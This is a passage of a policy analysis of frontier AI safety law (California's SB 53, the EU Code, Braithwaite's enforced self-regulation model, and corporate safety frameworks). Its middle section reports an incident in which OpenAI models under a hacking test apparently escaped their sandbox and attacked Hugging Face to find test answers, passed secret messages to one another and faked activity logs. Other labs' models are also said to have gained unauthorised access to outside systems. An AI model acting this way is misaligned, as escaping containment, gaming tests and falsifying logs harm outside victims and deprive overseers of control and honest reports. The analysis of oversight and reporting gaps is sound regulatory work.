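Braithwaite counted the ability to change rules quickly as a strength of his model, and some of these revisions show why. Anthropic's old biology tests no longer provided much information. Karnofsky also says ASL-3 concentrated the security team's effort on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's network, and he is unsure whether broader protection would have reduced more risk. If Anthropic could not revise its policy, it would have to keep following rules it knew were poor.

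A company can use the same procedure to remove a rule that works badly or one that works well but costs too much. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust, without needing any public official's agreement.

An agency with the power to approve amendments could ask whether a looser rule reflects something the company has learned about the risk or only about the burden of following the rule. Anthropic's longer interval between tests would probably pass, because rushing makes tests worse. Dropping the promise to pause would be harder to defend, because Anthropic still recommends the stronger safeguards for the whole industry but has concluded that adopting them alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. The agency could respond by refusing to approve weaker rules from Anthropic's competitors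 as well.

In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and "which such arguments are adequate". This closely resembles Braithwaite's approval step. Such an arrangement would not entirely remove the competitive pressure, because an American or European agency has no power over a foreign company that stays out of its market.

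Karnofsky wrote that no regulation had come close to requiring companies to pause under certain circumstances. A reader of his post asked what kind of law would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitments, and pointed out that the EU Code already lets signatories proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Anthropic signed the Code, so it still needs such a rule in Europe whatever its voluntary policy says. But Anthropic also writes the criteria for acceptable risk, and an agency that had to approve those criteria could stop the company from relaxing them.

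Requiring approval could also delay safety improvements. An agency could avoid this by letting stricter rules take effect at once and requiring approval only for looser ones. It could compare a proposed change with an outside text, such as METR's (2025) sample framework, which draws mostly on the safety chapter of the EU Code and which METR does not present as an ideal.

An agency would find it difficult to judge revisions that strengthen some commitments and weaken others. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and introduced Risk Reports in the same document, and the agency might want to accept the reports and refuse the rest. Karnofsky argues that this would make the reports less candid, because staff who know that an alarming report could halt development will be tempted to write a reassuring one. To decide whether he is right, the agency would need people who understand the tests well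 enough to dispute the company's interpretation of the results.

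## The Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's models

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

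### How the intrusion came to light

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, shut the intruder out and reported the attack to the FBI. On 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, it published an account of an automated attacker that had carried out more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and announced this on 21 July. Two accounts of how OpenAI found out both imply that it did not detect the attack itself. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's move away from full nonprofit control, writes that the company made the connection only after Hugging Face's announcement, while the California Attorney General's Office relays OpenAI's claim that Hugging Face informed it.

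OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. According to Not For Private Gain, its agents (copies of a model that each work through a task alone) had been using an improvised internal message board since 12 May. A team saw this in May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests.

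### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". A frontier developer must report any such incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

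| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
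| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers the kinds of things OpenAI's models did, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. But the act counts them only when the harm is very large. If the same models had broken into a hospital and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report it. The $1 billion threshold also excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares, so an attack that made its victim's share price collapse might still not qualify. The EU Code, by contrast, requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

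Only the last kind of incident can occur without actual harm. Its exception for tests is sensible, because researchers often provoke deception in order to study it, and reports of every successful attempt would overwhelm the office. KQED took the exception to cover OpenAI's test, but that seems too broad, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and the exception applies only to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. Mission Local reported in September that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI hadn't set out to elicit either behaviour.

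It is harder to tell whether this deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Models that hide what they are doing and then attack an outside company for days seem more likely to cause a catastrophe than models that don't. But OpenAI could argue that stealing the answers to a test is far less serious than killing 50 people, and the act does not define how large an increase in risk is material.

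The state read the definition differently. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. After the investigators published their findings about the logs later that month, a spokesperson for the office still told Mission Local that SB 53 was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for an ordinary theft of customer data, but here the AI models were the attackers.

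The law's computation threshold may be a simpler reason why the duty did not apply. If Anthropic's Sam McCandlish is right that the threshold left the intrusion unregulated, OpenAI had no duty to report anything the models did. Outsiders cannot check this without OpenAI's computation figures.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

A developer can break its framework without hurting anyone, so the state could in principle penalise OpenAI even though OpenAI had no incident to report. A framework must cover ten topics, including catastrophic risk from internal use. The act does not define "use", so OpenAI might object that running a model in a test does not count. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development as well as its use, so a framework should address testing.

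Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which binds the company under SB 53, is weaker than its older Preparedness Framework on several points relevant to the intrusion. The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer framework largely applies to models it releases. The Preparedness Framework also provides for outside groups to run evaluations and stress-test safeguards, but in the newer framework OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

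This makes a breach hard to prove. If the binding framework promises safeguards for internal tests, the state could argue that leaving the monitoring software off during a hacking test broke that promise. OpenAI would reply that it had promised only "appropriate" measures. If the framework barely covers internal use, the state could instead argue that OpenAI committed a separate violation by failing to publish a compliant document. The second argument would be easier to make because the court would not have to judge the quality of OpenAI's monitoring, but even a short passage on internal use might defeat it.

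In a related accusation, the California Attorney General's Office alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while failing to comply with "its own internal policies". The complaint's introduction does not name those policies. If the allegation is true, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53's ban on misleading statements. No court or agency has found that OpenAI violated the framework.

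### What outsiders could have learned

Under Braithwaite's model, the state might have learned of the problem from the compliance director's duty to report or from government audits. The duty to report would probably not have helped, because Braithwaite designed it for companies whose executives want to ignore a danger that their inspectors have recognised. OpenAI's staff seem not to have recognised this one. The staff who looked into the suspicious activity in June advised that the test could go on, and as far as is known, no manager overruled them.

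An audit would have had a better chance of exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The letter that state attorneys general sent to OpenAI in August cites a Reuters report that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests and had found monitoring systems disconnected in earlier tests. Government auditors would have struggled with the data too, but they could have found out that monitoring was off without reading it. They might also have found similar weaknesses at other developers. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them.

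California has no such auditors, and its other sources of information are weak. A warning sign that nobody at OpenAI understood would not appear in its regular risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. An employee worried about the tests could have gone to the Attorney General. The public can also report incidents through the office's portal, which the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as confidential. Hugging Face could have used the portal, but at first it did not know whose models had attacked it. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

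The public would not have learned much even if OpenAI had filed a report. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised, combined information about them once a year, starting in January 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

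Without OpenAI's disclosure, the public would have known only that an unidentified automated attacker had broken into Hugging Face. The FBI might eventually have traced the attacker. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED points out, but there was no equivalent duty of public disclosure for a company whose model did the hacking.

The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that it had paused another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Not For Private Gain, these companies had accidentally left their models in environments that were not isolated, and OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious. SB 53 did not require reports of the Anthropic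 and Meta incidents either. In September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had announced nothing similar by late July. Their models may not have escaped, or the companies may not have noticed or disclosed it. OpenAI's case suggests that the lack of an announcement is poor evidence of safety. The company admitted to the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That total probably includes minor cases, but the state learned of it through an investigation that SB 53's reporting rules had not prompted.

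Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's terms. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but said little about OpenAI's "organizational failures". Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it could not settle whether OpenAI had been careless.

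### The attorneys general

In the states' first formal response, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August. They told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the intrusion and any earlier ones and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later.

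The fifteen also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely. This would have reduced the immediate danger, but developers use such tests to find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A long halt would have left the company, and anyone relying on its framework, knowing less about how dangerous its models were.

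California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, and at the end of that month he announced an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

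Bonta is asking for civil penalties and a court order against the risky testing. SB 53 does not block his unfair competition and public nuisance claims, because its duties are "cumulative" with those in other laws. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could become part of the case.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company has a point, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems. But the state's case concerns what OpenAI knew beforehand, and the warnings in May and June are hard to dismiss. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

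### Proposals to change SB 53

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. OpenAI had opposed the stricter SB 1047.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defines these as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development, to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls. The definition doesn't require an injury, and it would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would not clearly cover agents that compromised only OpenAI's own systems, which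 also happened this summer, or a model that escaped and did nothing to anyone else. A regulator would most want to hear about those incidents, because they can come before an attack on outsiders.

Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers still find it surprising that a model can be dangerous before its release. The journalist Pranav Dixit described a more cynical view, that OpenAI gets to advertise how capable its unreleased models are and then take credit for restraint. Both could be true. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if California did not change the law.

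Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work wasn't finished. By September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress and had reason to defend the bill, which Newsom had vetoed. SB 1047's annual outside audits might well have found the missing monitoring, but an auditor could also have visited before the tests began, and OpenAI's staff had seen the warning signs without stopping the tests. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

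OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and there is no sign that lawmakers amended SB 53 before the session ended.

### The restructuring agreement

California also has leverage over OpenAI that does not depend on SB 53. In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting from a company controlled by a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain has been tracking.

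Under one concession, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity when they decide on safety and security, not the financial interests of shareholders. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can require changes, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and met no resistance.

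OpenAI agreed these terms with two states, so it cannot rewrite them on its website as it can its frameworks. The committee is also closer to Braithwaite's independent compliance group than anything SB 53 requires. But the agreement binds only OpenAI, and it sets who decides and on what grounds, not how safe a model must be. A director who sincerely believed that developing AI quickly served humanity could approve a risky test.

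The committee's independence is also doubtful. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. It is not known whether anyone told the members about the warning signs in May and June. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and OpenAI had not done so by September 2026.

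## Whether the laws bring in a standard the developer did not write

Braithwaite's model, the three state laws and the EU Code all leave the company to write its own rules, but they differ in how far anyone else can object to those rules.

| | Braithwaite's model | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The company | The company | The company | The company | The company, to specifications that independent experts wrote |
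| Minimum standard | Set by the legislature | None | None | None | The Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk, and "state of the art" under the Code |
| Approval | An agency accepts the rules or sends them back | None | None, though an office can make rules about detail | None | None for a company's own framework |
| Publication | Draft open to public comment | Published | Published | Published | Full text to the AI Office, at most a summary to the public |
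| Amendment | The agency must agree | The company decides and explains material changes | As in California | As in California | The company decides, logs every change and sends the AI Office the new text |
| Outside checking | Government audits and spot checks | None that is routine, but protection for whistleblowers | A state office with no power to inspect | Yearly audit by a firm the company chooses | Outside evaluators and the Commission's own tests |
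| Penalty | Criminal prosecution | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for infringing the Act |

In Braithwaite's model, a company writes its own rules, an agency refuses rules that fall below a minimum set by the legislature, and the company is penalized for breaking them. California, New York and Illinois have adopted the first and last steps, but not the legislative minimum or the agency review. The EU has no approval step either, but the AI Act requires a company to mitigate systemic risk regardless of what it promised in its framework.

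### Two firms with the same model

Suppose firm A promises to add three safeguards to any model that scores above 50% on a test of how well it helps people make pathogens. The safeguards are a filter on dangerous biology questions, identity checks for researchers who want the filter lifted, and monitoring for users who keep trying to get around it. Firm B promises "appropriate" measures against biological risk. Both firms train models that score 60% and release them with no safeguards.

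Firm A has broken SB 53, and the Attorney General could prove it from the framework, the score and the release date. Firm B would reply that it had looked at the score and judged that no measures were appropriate. To win, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that a score of 60% made some safeguards necessary, a standard that the statute does not contain. In practice only firm A has broken the law, though the public faces the same danger from both models.

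Firm B might violate New York's requirement for detail by writing a vague framework, but not by releasing the model. An Illinois auditor would find firm A's breach at once, but could report only that firm B's promise was impossible to test. The European Commission could pursue both firms under the AI Act. In Braithwaite's scheme, the agency would have sent firm B's framework back and asked for a number.

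SB 53 does put a little pressure on firm B, which must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model. Readers could see the score and ask why the firm did not act on it.

Even firm A might save money by breaking its promise. Braithwaite relied on a calculation by Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1979), in which a firm complies with a rule only if compliance costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose the three safeguards would cost firm A $10 million in staff time and lost sales, and the state has a 30% chance of discovering and proving the breach. That is a high estimate, given that California has no inspectors.

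| | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at 30% | Chance of punishment at which complying becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $300,000 | None, since even certain punishment costs less than $10 million |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $900,000 | None, for the same reason |
| EU, company with $20 billion in revenue | $600 million | $180 million | About 1.7% |

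The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission might impose far less for a first offence. California could count violations separately, but at a 30% chance of punishment, it would take 34 violations, each carrying the maximum penalty, to make complying cheaper than breaking the law.

Getting caught would also damage the company's reputation. With California's fine at $1 million, firm A would comply if it expected exposure to cost it more than about $32 million in lost business or investment. That is not much for a leading developer. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic was pitching one of the largest share offerings in history that October. So the fine matters mostly because it comes with an official finding that the company broke its word.

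Raising the fine alone would not fix this. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's firms face a standard that somebody else sets, so they can only comply or risk a penalty. Firm A can also rewrite its framework before the release, replacing the 50% threshold with "appropriate" measures and publishing a justification. If California raised its maximum fine to the European level, breaking the promise would cost firm A $180 million on average and keeping it would cost $10 million, while withdrawing it would bring some bad press. There is little evidence that developers already behave this way, since competition explains most of the loosening so far, but the incentive grows with the fine. In the EU, firm A would still have a duty to reduce the risk after withdrawing the promise.

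### The argument that the laws entrench circularity

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in its paper against adopting SB 53 as the national standard that a large developer could comply with the law while admitting that it made almost no effort to deal with catastrophic risk. A company that regrets a commitment can drop it by publishing an update. SB 53 also does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model it already sells.

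The last point is right unless the company has promised something in its own framework. The first is a bit too strong, because a company that openly wrote "nothing" in its framework might not have described an approach to safeguards, and it would lose customers and attract official attention. But firm B's framework amounts to much the same thing in more polite wording.

ARI also noted that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from which the state took its "trust but verify" approach, had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. The legislature put off most of that verification. Stanford Law School's analysis attributes this to politics, since California's politicians had already rejected the stronger provisions. ARI proposed New York's duty to have reasonable safeguards as the model for Congress, but New York has since repealed it.

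SB 53's first topic covers national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the statute only requires a developer to describe its approach to them. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* overstates this as a duty to show alignment with the standards. The best practices also come largely from the developers. The legislature's findings, reproduced in the compliance-case dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), call the leading developers' use of frameworks "an industry best practice". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they meet their own definition and interpret the results. Under industry consensus, several companies do this instead of one. That is some improvement, because a company far behind the others has to explain itself, but nobody outside the industry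 has set the standard.

An industry can agree on a standard that is too low. When Braithwaite wrote, underground coal mining killed 0.75 of every thousand American miners a year and 0.19 of every thousand British miners, and he suggested that Congress tell the regulator not to accept the existing "state of the art". Even a good consensus among AI developers would be hard to use as a benchmark because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use.

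The laws may also make a weak framework look better than it is. OpenAI answered the Midas Project's accusation partly by saying it was confident it complied with SB 53. A customer could easily take such a statement to mean that California had found the company's safety measures adequate, when no official had judged them.

Developers can help write the statutes as well as the frameworks. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than a bipartisan bill already before the House, and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. If Congress passed a law like that, the standard would be external only in a formal sense, because a developer would have helped write it.

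Government rules in general have this problem, though. Braithwaite quoted a former president of the American drug manufacturers' association, who said his group had commented on 60 proposed regulations in three or four years. At least a third never appeared in final form, and every one included a significant part of the group's suggestions. An official of the British equivalent told him that many government regulations were written in its offices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills, the EU Act and companies' own frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the emerging consensus on frontier AI as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". A standard that developers influenced can still bind a developer that would rather ignore it, and Firm B faces no such standard.

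### The argument that they loosen it

Defenders of the laws can point out that developers' promises are now binding. Before 2026 a developer that skipped a promised test risked only criticism. In February OpenAI had to explain how it read one table row, partly because the row might have legal force. But California has not announced a case over it, and OpenAI later named a vaguer document as its framework under SB 53. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. So far the laws have most clearly affected which promises companies put in the legal document and which they leave in the voluntary one, though a court judgment against a developer would quickly change that.

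Publication also lets people compare frameworks, which the same paper says could help several groups. Regulators could spot gaps that call for new rules, investors could judge their exposure, and businesses that build on a model could see what liability they might inherit. If every developer's framework has the same gap, researchers would learn which safety methods need work. Such comparisons are useful, but METR was making them before any state required developers to publish frameworks. The laws extend them to companies that preferred not to publish.

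Comparing frameworks only shows what developers have promised to do. Braithwaite could compare companies' results. Westmoreland Coal had 21 lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours worked, and United States Steel had 3. A regulator with those figures knows which company to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and standardised external audits do not exist. Illinois's audits should improve this from 2028.

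Comparison between developers can also lower standards. Anthropic's current policy ties its strongest safeguards partly to whether competitors have them, so a competitor's weak framework gives Anthropic a documented reason not to adopt those safeguards.

The best case for the laws, which Scott Singer and colleagues make in *Trust but Verify*, is that regulators will learn from them, so circularity today might be worth accepting for a good standard in a few years. That learning got off to a poor start in the summer of 2026. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, without disclosing it, that the company's agents had hijacked a German website. *Trust but Verify* lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents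 among California's remaining tasks.

California's officials may have learned something from the confidential summaries on internal use, but outsiders cannot tell. Most of what lawmakers know about the summer's incidents came from victims, journalists, the companies' own announcements and the Attorney General's investigation. The European Commission has learned more by asking, because it can demand answers from every provider and test the models itself.

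The last argument is that courts may use a published framework as evidence of reasonable care. A person who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused an injury. The developer did not write that standard, which applied to developers before any of these laws. Braithwaite quoted the sociologist William Evan, who observed that judges increasingly recognised private rules in such disputes, as when a patient suing a doctor cites the American Medical Association's code of ethics.

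A doctor's profession wrote that code, whereas a developer writes its own framework, so the framework could help either side. Someone injured by firm A's model would show the jury that the company had identified the danger, named the safeguards and left them out. Firm B would argue that it had done what its framework required. That argument should not help it much, because American courts do not treat even an industry-wide practice as conclusive proof of reasonable care. In a 1932 case, the court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm that a radio would have warned the tugs about, even though few tugs carried radios then.

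Many courts also refuse to hold a company to internal rules stricter than ordinary care, because they don't want to discourage companies from setting such rules. SB 53 instead penalises a company for breaking its own stricter rules.

Negligence law could therefore reach both firms, and the new statutes help by creating a record of the evidence. But negligence law applies only after someone has been harmed, and the victim must prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. This is a slow and uncertain way to set a standard for preventing the catastrophes these laws address. No American court has yet decided what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer.

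### What the statutes add to the law on deception

A company that breaks a public promise may also be deceiving people, which American law prohibited long before SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In October 2026 it used this authority to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic, in an investigation it had begun that summer. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations.

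*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands ran to more than 50 pages for each company and covered marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. With both, the agency can check what a company told the public against what it did. The FTC did not need a frontier AI law to send the demands. A group of state attorneys general also acted without one when they sued OpenAI the same day, under their own consumer protection laws, for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

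Existing law has some advantages over SB 53. It covers models of any size and statements in any document. OpenAI and Anthropic have each separated the framework that binds them under SB 53 from a more ambitious voluntary one, but falsely claiming to follow the voluntary one could still be deceptive. The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair, regardless of what the company has promised, if it causes consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

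SB 53's main addition to the law on deception is a duty to disclose. A company that says nothing about pathogens deceives nobody, so under deception law alone, companies have even more reason to stay silent than they have to be vague under SB 53. SB 53 also makes enforcement simpler. To prove deception, the FTC generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, and few people choose a chatbot after reading its maker's safety framework. Under SB 53, the state only has to show that the company broke its framework. The whistleblower rules also help, because they protect the employees best placed to know that a public statement is false.

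Neither body of law is good at telling a developer in advance how much safety is enough. The FTC decides case by case, often by negotiating an order in which the company agrees to specific practices and pays if it breaks them. For that company, the order is quite close to a set of rules approved by an agency. But it comes after the trouble, and the agency has wide discretion about whom to pursue. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Curi wrote that the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning to investors that the government would scrutinise it disproportionately. Anthropic also said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. If an agency is going to influence how models are designed, a published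 standard would be fairer than an investigation and easier for other developers to follow.

### Should private companies write law?

Some critics object to enforcing privately written rules at all. In 1936, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let coal producers set the price of coal and fix miners' wages, hours and working conditions. By 1980 the Court had become more relaxed, and it declined to review a decision upholding the power of the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, to regulate part of the securities market. According to a law review note that Braithwaite drew on, the outcomes differed because judges had mostly worried about companies regulating their competitors, and had upheld laws that left the final authority with the government.

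The worry hardly applies to a firm that binds only itself. Anthropic's framework imposes no obligations on Google. SB 53 enforces the framework much as a court enforces a contract, and nobody thinks two companies are legislating when they sign a contract.

If a state began to enforce "industry-consensus best practices" against companies that had not adopted them, the largest developers would be writing rules for smaller rivals, and might prefer rules that only large companies can afford. The EU Code's "state of the art" carries a little of this risk, though independent experts wrote the Code and the Commission decides how to apply it. New York's office would create the same risk if it turned the leading companies' practices into requirements without judging them first.

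There is also a democratic objection, which applies even if firm B's standard binds only firm B. When firm B chooses its threshold, it decides how much danger other people will live with, and they have no say. Braithwaite's answer was to give the elected government a veto, which SB 53 does not do. The law's defenders can fairly reply that firm B already had this power before SB 53 and used it without telling anyone, but the law does not reduce that power.

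### What would complete the model

The most important thing missing is a minimum standard. Without one, regulators and auditors can judge a framework by little except officials' opinions and the company's own promises. A minimum standard would also let the state act against firm B even if nobody approves frameworks, as the AI Act does and as New York's repealed ban would have done. A legislature could start with a crude standard, despite the usual objection that nobody knows where to set one. For coal mines, Braithwaite suggested refusing any rules that did not improve on existing protection. A legislature could adapt this idea by forbidding an agency to accept a framework weaker than the company's last one without good evidence for the change. That would not help with a company whose first framework was bad, so the law would also need a short list of dangers that every framework must guard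 against in stated terms.

Approval would settle early what firm B's "appropriate" means, and it would give the public the veto that SB 53 lacks. Its main drawback is delay. Braithwaite noted that in 1973 the American nuclear regulator took an average of six months to approve construction permits when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an opponent had full standing, which is long enough for several generations of AI models to come out. An agency could avoid most of the delay by setting itself a deadline and by approving frameworks, which change a few times a year, rather than each model.

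Audits make it more likely that the state will catch a company breaking its promises. But even if firm A were certain to be caught, it would find it cheaper to pay a $1 million fine than to keep its promises, so audits need to come with larger penalties. The auditors do not have to be civil servants. To show how far self-regulation could extend inspections, Braithwaite noted that the securities dealers' association inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while the government's securities regulator inspected 5.5% of the dealers outside the association in 1969. An inspection body funded by the whole industry also depends less on any one company than an auditor hired by that company does.

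Three bills in Congress in late 2026 contain different parts of a system of government-set safety standards and outside checks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and that none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft whose sponsors released an outline on 19 November, comes closest to supplying the whole system. The government would set safety standards, place its own evaluators inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, with independent organisations doing the verification. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations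 for audits, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) described the original FRONTIER Act in July as built around risk-management frameworks, audits and uniform national rules.

Braithwaite wanted an agency to approve rules, but the bills mostly provide for approving models. The closest to his scheme is a clause in the SAFE AI Act that would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to "specify" and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Each company would write its own limit, and exceeding it would break the state's rules as well as the company's.

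In a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act clearly offers all of these, but it has a single Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

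The Trump administration is moving faster without a statute. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Until someone outside the companies sets a standard, those auditors will have little to judge a developer against except its own framework.
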